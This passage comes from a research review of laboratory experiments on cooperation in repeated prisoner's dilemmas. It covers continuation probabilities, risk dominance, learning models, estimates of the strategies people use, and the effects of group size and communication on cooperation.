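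| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 56.8% | 85.1% |

In the first match, raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4 did not increase cooperation. The cooperation rates at the two values were almost identical for rewards of 32 and 48, and for a reward of 40 the rate was lower at δ = 3/4, though not significantly. Over all matches, the same change in δ increased cooperation by 16 percentage points for a reward of 32, 42 points for 40 and 46 points for 48.

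To track learning, Dal Bó and Fréchette compared matches that began in the first ten rounds of a session with matches that began in rounds 111 to 120, counting rounds across all matches. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, the rate of cooperation in the first round of a match fell from 29 percent to 5.5 percent. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31 percent to about 14 percent within forty rounds, then recovered to 22 percent. Where it was both an equilibrium and risk dominant, the rate rose from 47 percent to 71 percent.

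These results led Dal Bó and Fréchette to argue that cooperation may need to be an equilibrium in order to develop with experience, but that this is not sufficient. The main evidence that it is not sufficient comes from the two treatments in which cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. In one, with a reward of 32, δ was 0.75 and the threshold was 0.72, so anyone who believed δ was slightly lower than announced could have put it below the threshold. In the other, the margin was wider, with δ at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.40, yet people cooperated even less.

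Their evidence that a cooperative equilibrium is necessary for cooperation comes from a single treatment, though Dal Bó's single-round games and 65-point game at δ = 1/2 also support this. The fixed eight-round matches of Aoyagi and colleagues are a counterexample if the claim extends to games with a known ending. Standard theory allows no cooperation in those matches, yet about 80 percent of experienced players cooperated in the first round.

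Risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation either. With δ = 1/2 and a reward of 48, defecting on a cooperator gains only 2 points, worth about a cent, and δ is above both thresholds. People nevertheless defected in 61 percent of first rounds. Cooperating with someone who always defects loses 13 points, so Grim does better than always defecting only if the chance of meeting a Grim player is above 38 percent. If the roughly 39 percent of first-round choices that were cooperative came from people playing Grim, a participant who judged the others correctly would have gained almost nothing by switching between the two strategies.

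The same comparison makes widespread defection look reasonable in other treatments. With δ = 1/2 and a reward of 40, a player needed a 72 percent chance of meeting Grim for cooperation to pay, but people cooperated in only 19 percent of first rounds. Everyone would have earned more if all had cooperated, but a person who switched to cooperation alone would have earned less.

### Different outcomes in the same game

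Sessions of the same treatment did not always develop in the same way. Cooperation was an equilibrium in 15 of the 18 sessions, but in eight of those the cooperation rate was lower in the last match than in the first. The rate fell even in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was also risk dominant. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each comparison uses one choice per match from each of at most 20 people. All three sessions with δ = 3/4 and a reward of 48 reached high cooperation rates.

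Such differences are to be expected in a game with several equilibria. Participants met only others in their own session, so a few early defections could make a whole group more wary. Dal Bó had found that past experience had a similar effect at δ = 1/2. Under the same rules and payoffs, people cooperated 38 percent of the time if they had just played matches with δ = 3/4, but only 15 percent if they had just played single rounds. Their earlier play had given them different expectations of one another.

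More practice would probably not have made cooperation universal in every treatment. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a model in which people revise their expectations after each match, and simulated up to 1,000 matches. With a reward of 48, cooperation became almost universal when δ was 3/4 but stayed at about 40 percent when δ was 1/2. In the two treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell to about the level of single-round games. These simulations assume that people would keep learning in the same way and would choose only between Always Defect and Tit for Tat.

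Even after dozens of matches, Dal Bó and Fréchette's participants often failed to reach the most profitable equilibrium available to them. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore caution against assuming that firms will reach theirs, as economists who study price-fixing often do. The amount by which δ exceeds the equilibrium threshold does not reliably predict cooperation either. This margin is larger with δ = 1/2 and a reward of 48 (0.42) than with δ = 3/4 and a reward of 40 (0.35), but people cooperated 39 percent of the time in the first treatment and 61 percent in the second. The basin of attraction ranks these two treatments correctly, and among all six it misorders only the pair with basins of 0.72 and 0.81, where cooperation was low in both.

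## Data pooled across experiments and tests of what predicts cooperation

The 2011 experiment covered six games at one university. To see how widely its results hold, Dal Bó and Fréchette collected the individual choices from 15 papers for their survey. The data contain 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, in 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ. They included only prisoner's dilemmas in which partners stayed together for a whole match, saw each other's choices and faced a constant δ. If an experimenter changed the game partway through a session, Dal Bó and Fréchette used only the data from before the change. Every game has data through at least the seventh match.

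### Why the early studies found so little

For each match number, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how first-round cooperation depends on δ, g and ℓ. They then applied these estimates to the payoffs Roth and Murnighan used in 1978.

| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in 1978 | 19.0% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Estimate, first match | 48.6% | 55.5% | 62.2% |
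| Estimate, seventh match | 29.8% | 49.3% | 68.9% |
| Estimate, fifteenth match | 19.6% | 50.3% | 80.8% |

Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds just under 14 percentage points to predicted cooperation in a first match and 61 points by the fifteenth. Beginners cooperate about half the time whatever δ is, but with practice they cooperate less when δ is low and more when it is high. Roth and Murnighan's participants in 1978 played one match at each δ, and their cooperation rose by 17 points over the same range, about as much as that of beginners in later experiments.

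The estimate for the fifteenth match is less certain, because only 14 of the 32 games and 1,030 of the participants remain by then. Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote 40 percent of the papers, and those papers supplied 73 percent of the participants. In an appendix, Dal Bó and Fréchette repeated the analysis using only other researchers' papers. The predicted effect of δ grew from 13 points in the first match to 38 in the seventh, but was back at 13 in the fifteenth, for which they had only six games and 270 people. The effect therefore grows over the first seven matches even without their own experiments, but the 61-point figure depends on including them.

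### Equilibrium, risk and the loss from cooperating alone

In the seventh match, people cooperated in 49 percent of first rounds of games where cooperation was an equilibrium and 14 percent where it was not. The gap was half as large in the first match. It widened because people cooperated less in games where cooperation was not an equilibrium.

This comparison is a weaker test of the equilibrium threshold than it seems, because about six in seven of the people in the non-equilibrium games were playing single-round games, which have no shadow of the future. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder leave out single-round games, combine 103 sessions from the survey with 58 newer ones, and average cooperation over all rounds.

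| Continuation probability | Sessions | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Below the equilibrium threshold | 20 | 10.5% |
| Between the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds | 28 | 18.6% |
| Above both thresholds | 113 | 53.6% |

The cooperation rate is only 8 percentage points higher where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant than where it is not an equilibrium. The rate is another 35 points higher where cooperation is also risk dominant. The gap is similar in the survey's first-round data for the seventh match, where 56 percent cooperated when cooperation was risk dominant and 16 percent when it was not.

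These averages combine games with very different cooperation rates. With δ = 0.875 and both g and ℓ at 1/3, 86 percent of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh match. With δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, hardly anyone did, although the equilibrium threshold was 0.5. The risk-dominance threshold in that game was 0.9, because a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what a round of mutual cooperation earned. Exceeding the risk-dominance threshold did not ensure cooperation either. In two games with δ = 0.875 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.8, only 30 and 35 percent cooperated, though each game had 20 participants.

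The loss, ℓ, does not affect the equilibrium threshold, so it should matter only to players who think the other player might defect. In the pooled data, raising ℓ by 1 (the amount mutual cooperation earns in a round) reduced first-round cooperation in the seventh match by about 8 percentage points. The reduction was 15 points when the data came only from other researchers' papers. Dal Bó and Fréchette take the effect of ℓ as a sign of strategic uncertainty.

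A higher ℓ reduced cooperation by about 6 points in the first match, before anyone had lost anything. In later matches, it may also reduce cooperation because people who have just lost a lot by cooperating are reluctant to try again, even if they don't calculate the risk.

The basin of attraction of Always Defect takes ℓ into account, and cooperation generally rises as the basin shrinks. The relationship is much clearer once the basin is below one half. When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in single-round games. The margin by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold predicts cooperation similarly. The two measures are too closely correlated (−0.92) in the games experimenters have chosen for the survey to establish which is the better predictor.

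### What people learn from their matches

People in the same session have different experiences because chance determines their partners and the lengths of their matches. People were 12 percentage points more likely to open a match with cooperation if their partner in the previous match had done so, although the new partner was usually a different person. This is consistent with people using each match to revise their estimate of how cooperative the group is.

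Participants were about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous match had lasted fifteen rounds rather than five. This effect is more puzzling, because the length of one match carries no information about the length of the next, and most of Dal Bó's participants knew what length to expect. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that it may come from the minority who did not know, or from people who learn from a long match how much they can earn by cooperating. Both effects were about as large in other researchers' papers.

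People also differ from the start. Those who cooperated in the first round of their first match were 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in later matches, after controlling for the game and their experience. But researchers have found few traits that predict who will cooperate. According to the survey, risk aversion, gender, economics training and altruism do not reliably predict cooperation in games where it is an equilibrium. Eugenio Proto and colleagues grouped participants by their scores on an intelligence test. When δ was high, both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but only the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate.

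The survey also describes an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens that tested whether people consider future rounds when deciding to cooperate. Participants could make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more when another round would follow, although cooperation was not an equilibrium. Differences in generosity between people cannot explain this difference, because the same person made both choices. Few cooperated in a last round, even when they knew that their partner had done so.

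### Which strategies people use

If people cooperate because of what may follow, their choices should depend on what their partner has done. To estimate the strategies behind those choices, researchers list possible strategies and assume that each participant follows one of them throughout, with occasional mistakes. They then find the share of participants using each strategy that best fits the data. In 15 of the 17 games for which the survey reports strategies, Always Defect, Grim and Tit for Tat together accounted for more than half of participants. In the 2011 experiment, the estimated share of Always Defect was 91 percent with δ = 1/2 and a reward of 32, and zero with δ = 3/4 and a reward of 48.

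Grim and Tit for Tat are harder to tell apart, because both cooperate for as long as the partner does. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore asked people in a later experiment to specify their plans in advance. With δ = 3/4 and a reward of 48, 35 percent chose Grim and 30 percent Tit for Tat. For the same game in 2011, the estimates from people's choices had been 2 percent for Grim and 55 percent for Tit for Tat. Both methods indicate that people reward cooperation and punish defection, but the estimated shares of the two strategies are unreliable. Tit for Tat is not subgame-perfect, so many people punish in ways that would not be credible in theory.

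Yves Breitmoser proposed in 2015 that, after the first round, experienced players mostly randomize. In this account, they are very likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and very unlikely to after mutual defection. If only one player cooperated, both cooperate in the next round with the same intermediate probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five fixed strategies, with no allowance for mistakes, account for 84 percent of play from the fifth match on in matches longer than one round. The five are the three above, always cooperating, and a version of Tit for Tat that starts by defecting.

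But much of this play consists of unbroken cooperation or unbroken defection, which Breitmoser's account also predicts. The two accounts' predictions differ most after a round in which only one player cooperated. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, the player who had cooperated did so again 31 percent of the time, and the player who had defected switched to cooperation 33 percent of the time. Under both Grim and Tit for Tat, the player who had cooperated should defect. The near-equal rates favor Breitmoser's description of average behavior. They don't show that individuals randomize, because a mixture of people with different strategies and error rates could produce the same pattern. Only 14 percent of choices follow a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected, which helps explain why both accounts fit most of the data.

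### Predicting cooperation in new sessions

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder use Breitmoser's description in a model meant to predict how much a group will cooperate, without any data on that group's choices. The model has six parameters and treats everyone as identical at the start. It works as follows:

1. In the first round of a match, a person cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βΔ + E))). Here Δ is δ minus the risk-dominance threshold, and E is the person's accumulated experience, which starts at zero.
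2. In later rounds, only the previous round matters. The estimated probability of cooperating is 99.5 percent after mutual cooperation, 35.5 percent if only one player cooperated and 1.2 percent after mutual defection.
3. After the match, the person's total rescaled payoff is multiplied by a learning rate, 0.182. The result is added to E if the person opened with cooperation, and subtracted if the person opened with defection.
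4. The simulated players then change partners and repeat the process, in matches of the same lengths as in the real session.

Suppose that g and ℓ are both 2 and δ is 0.8, which is the risk-dominance threshold. A person has a 43 percent probability of cooperating in the first round of the first match. Five rounds of mutual cooperation earn 5 and raise that probability to 66 percent for the next match. Someone who defects on a cooperator, then goes through four rounds of mutual defection, earns 3, and the probability falls to 31 percent. Someone who cooperates with a defector, then goes through mutual defection, loses 2, and the probability falls to about 35 percent. In the model, ℓ therefore affects cooperation through bad experiences as well as through Δ.

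To test the model, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided the sessions into ten groups and predicted each group using parameters estimated from the other nine. The model's typical error in predicting a session's average cooperation rate was about 12 percentage points. Predicting the same rate for every session gave an error of 23 points, and using Δ alone gave 14. The best machine-learning method did about as well as the model. When they predicted games with a range of Δ left out of the estimation, the model's error was 13 points and the best machine-learning method's was 15, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

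The learning model predicts cooperation only slightly better than Δ alone. The simulations use match lengths that nobody could have known beforehand, so the model's predictions are not quite forecasts.

The model also predicts that groups playing the same game can reach very different levels of cooperation. When δ is slightly above the risk-dominance threshold, opening with cooperation and opening with defection earn about the same on average. A few lucky pairings or long matches can then increase cooperation in a group, and a few unlucky pairings or short matches can reduce it. Mutual defection has a rescaled payoff of zero, so once a group has stopped cooperating, further experience does not restore cooperation.

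Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 1,000 groups of 14 people playing 10,000 matches with δ = 1/2 and a reward of 48. The median group ended with 40 percent cooperation, but the middle 90 percent of groups ranged from 0 to 79 percent. With 1,000 people in each group, the range was 24 to 60 percent. When every match also had the expected length, the range shrank to 44 to 49 percent. With the same δ but a reward of 32, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, nearly all groups of 14 ended below 5 percent cooperation.

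No one has run an experiment nearly this long (the median session had 21 matches), so it is an extrapolation to say that these differences are permanent. Cooperation rates in real sessions do vary most where the model predicts they should. Where δ was up to 0.15 above the risk-dominance threshold, the middle 90 percent of sessions had cooperation rates of 15 to 70 percent, compared with 3 to 26 percent where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Some of this spread comes from differences between the games in each group. Still, researchers who run two or three sessions per treatment could easily mistake chance for an effect of the payoffs.

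*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the long-run value of each choice by trial and error, in games with the payoffs of the 2011 experiment and values of δ up to 0.95. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The algorithms rarely used Grim when they trained with a fixed partner, but often did when they changed partners within larger groups. Algorithms that experimented more cooperated more than people when δ and the reward were both very high, so the comparison depends on how researchers set up the training.

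### Changing the uncertainty itself

In two-player games, changing g, ℓ or δ alters the rewards as well as the risk. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) varied the risk by changing the number of players. Each player earned $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated earned $20 + X, and a player who cooperated while anyone else defected earned $11 − X. X was either $9 or $1, and δ was 3/4.

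Opening with cooperation costs X in the first round whatever the others do. If they all cooperate, it gains $9 in each later round, or $27 over an average of three later rounds. Cooperation pays if the chance that everyone else cooperates is at least X/27. If each of the others cooperates independently with probability p, that chance is p^(N−1) in a group of N. With X at $9, p must be at least 0.33 in a pair but 0.69 in a group of four. Boczoń and colleagues chose the other two treatments to give the same two basins with X at $1. The table shows cooperation in the last five of twenty matches.

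| Players | X | Basin of Always Defect | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

For a given X, larger groups cooperated much less, as the basin predicts. Group size would have made no difference if people had expected the other players all to act alike. The basin also predicts that treatments with the same basin will have the same cooperation rate. In later rounds, the rates were roughly the same when the basin was 0.33 but not when it was 0.69. In first rounds, they differed at both values. People were far more willing to try cooperating when it risked only $1. The basin therefore predicts whether a group keeps cooperating better than it predicts whether its members try to cooperate.

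If uncertainty about the other players holds cooperation back, letting people talk should help. Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four with X at $9 exchange messages before each of the last ten matches. First-round cooperation rose from almost zero to more than 90 percent, and about 80 percent of choices in later rounds were cooperative. The payoffs had not changed, so they cannot have been what prevented cooperation. However, talking may also make people feel closer or more obliged to one another, and the experiment did not separate these effects from reduced uncertainty.

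Messages increased cooperation much less when δ was 1/2, the lowest value at which cooperation can be an equilibrium in that game. At that value, the basin of attraction of always defecting is 1. People cooperated in 30 percent of first rounds but only 4 percent of later rounds.

In further sessions, Boczoń and colleagues changed the group size after ten matches, keeping X at $9. First-round cooperation jumped from 18 to 60 percent as soon as groups of four became pairs. When pairs became groups of four, it fell gradually, reaching 17 percent by the twentieth match. Habits from the earlier game therefore slowed the adjustment to larger groups but did not prevent it.

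Asking people what they expect gives more direct evidence. In the random-ending matches of Aoyagi and colleagues, 94 percent of those who thought their partner would probably cooperate in round one cooperated themselves, compared with 39 percent of those who thought their partner probably would not. People underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 percentage points on average, and most used strategies that were the best reply to their own beliefs or close to it. They reported each belief just after making their choice, so some may have adjusted the belief to fit the choice. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked people which strategies they expected others to choose. Beliefs again strongly predicted cooperation, and they became more accurate with experience.
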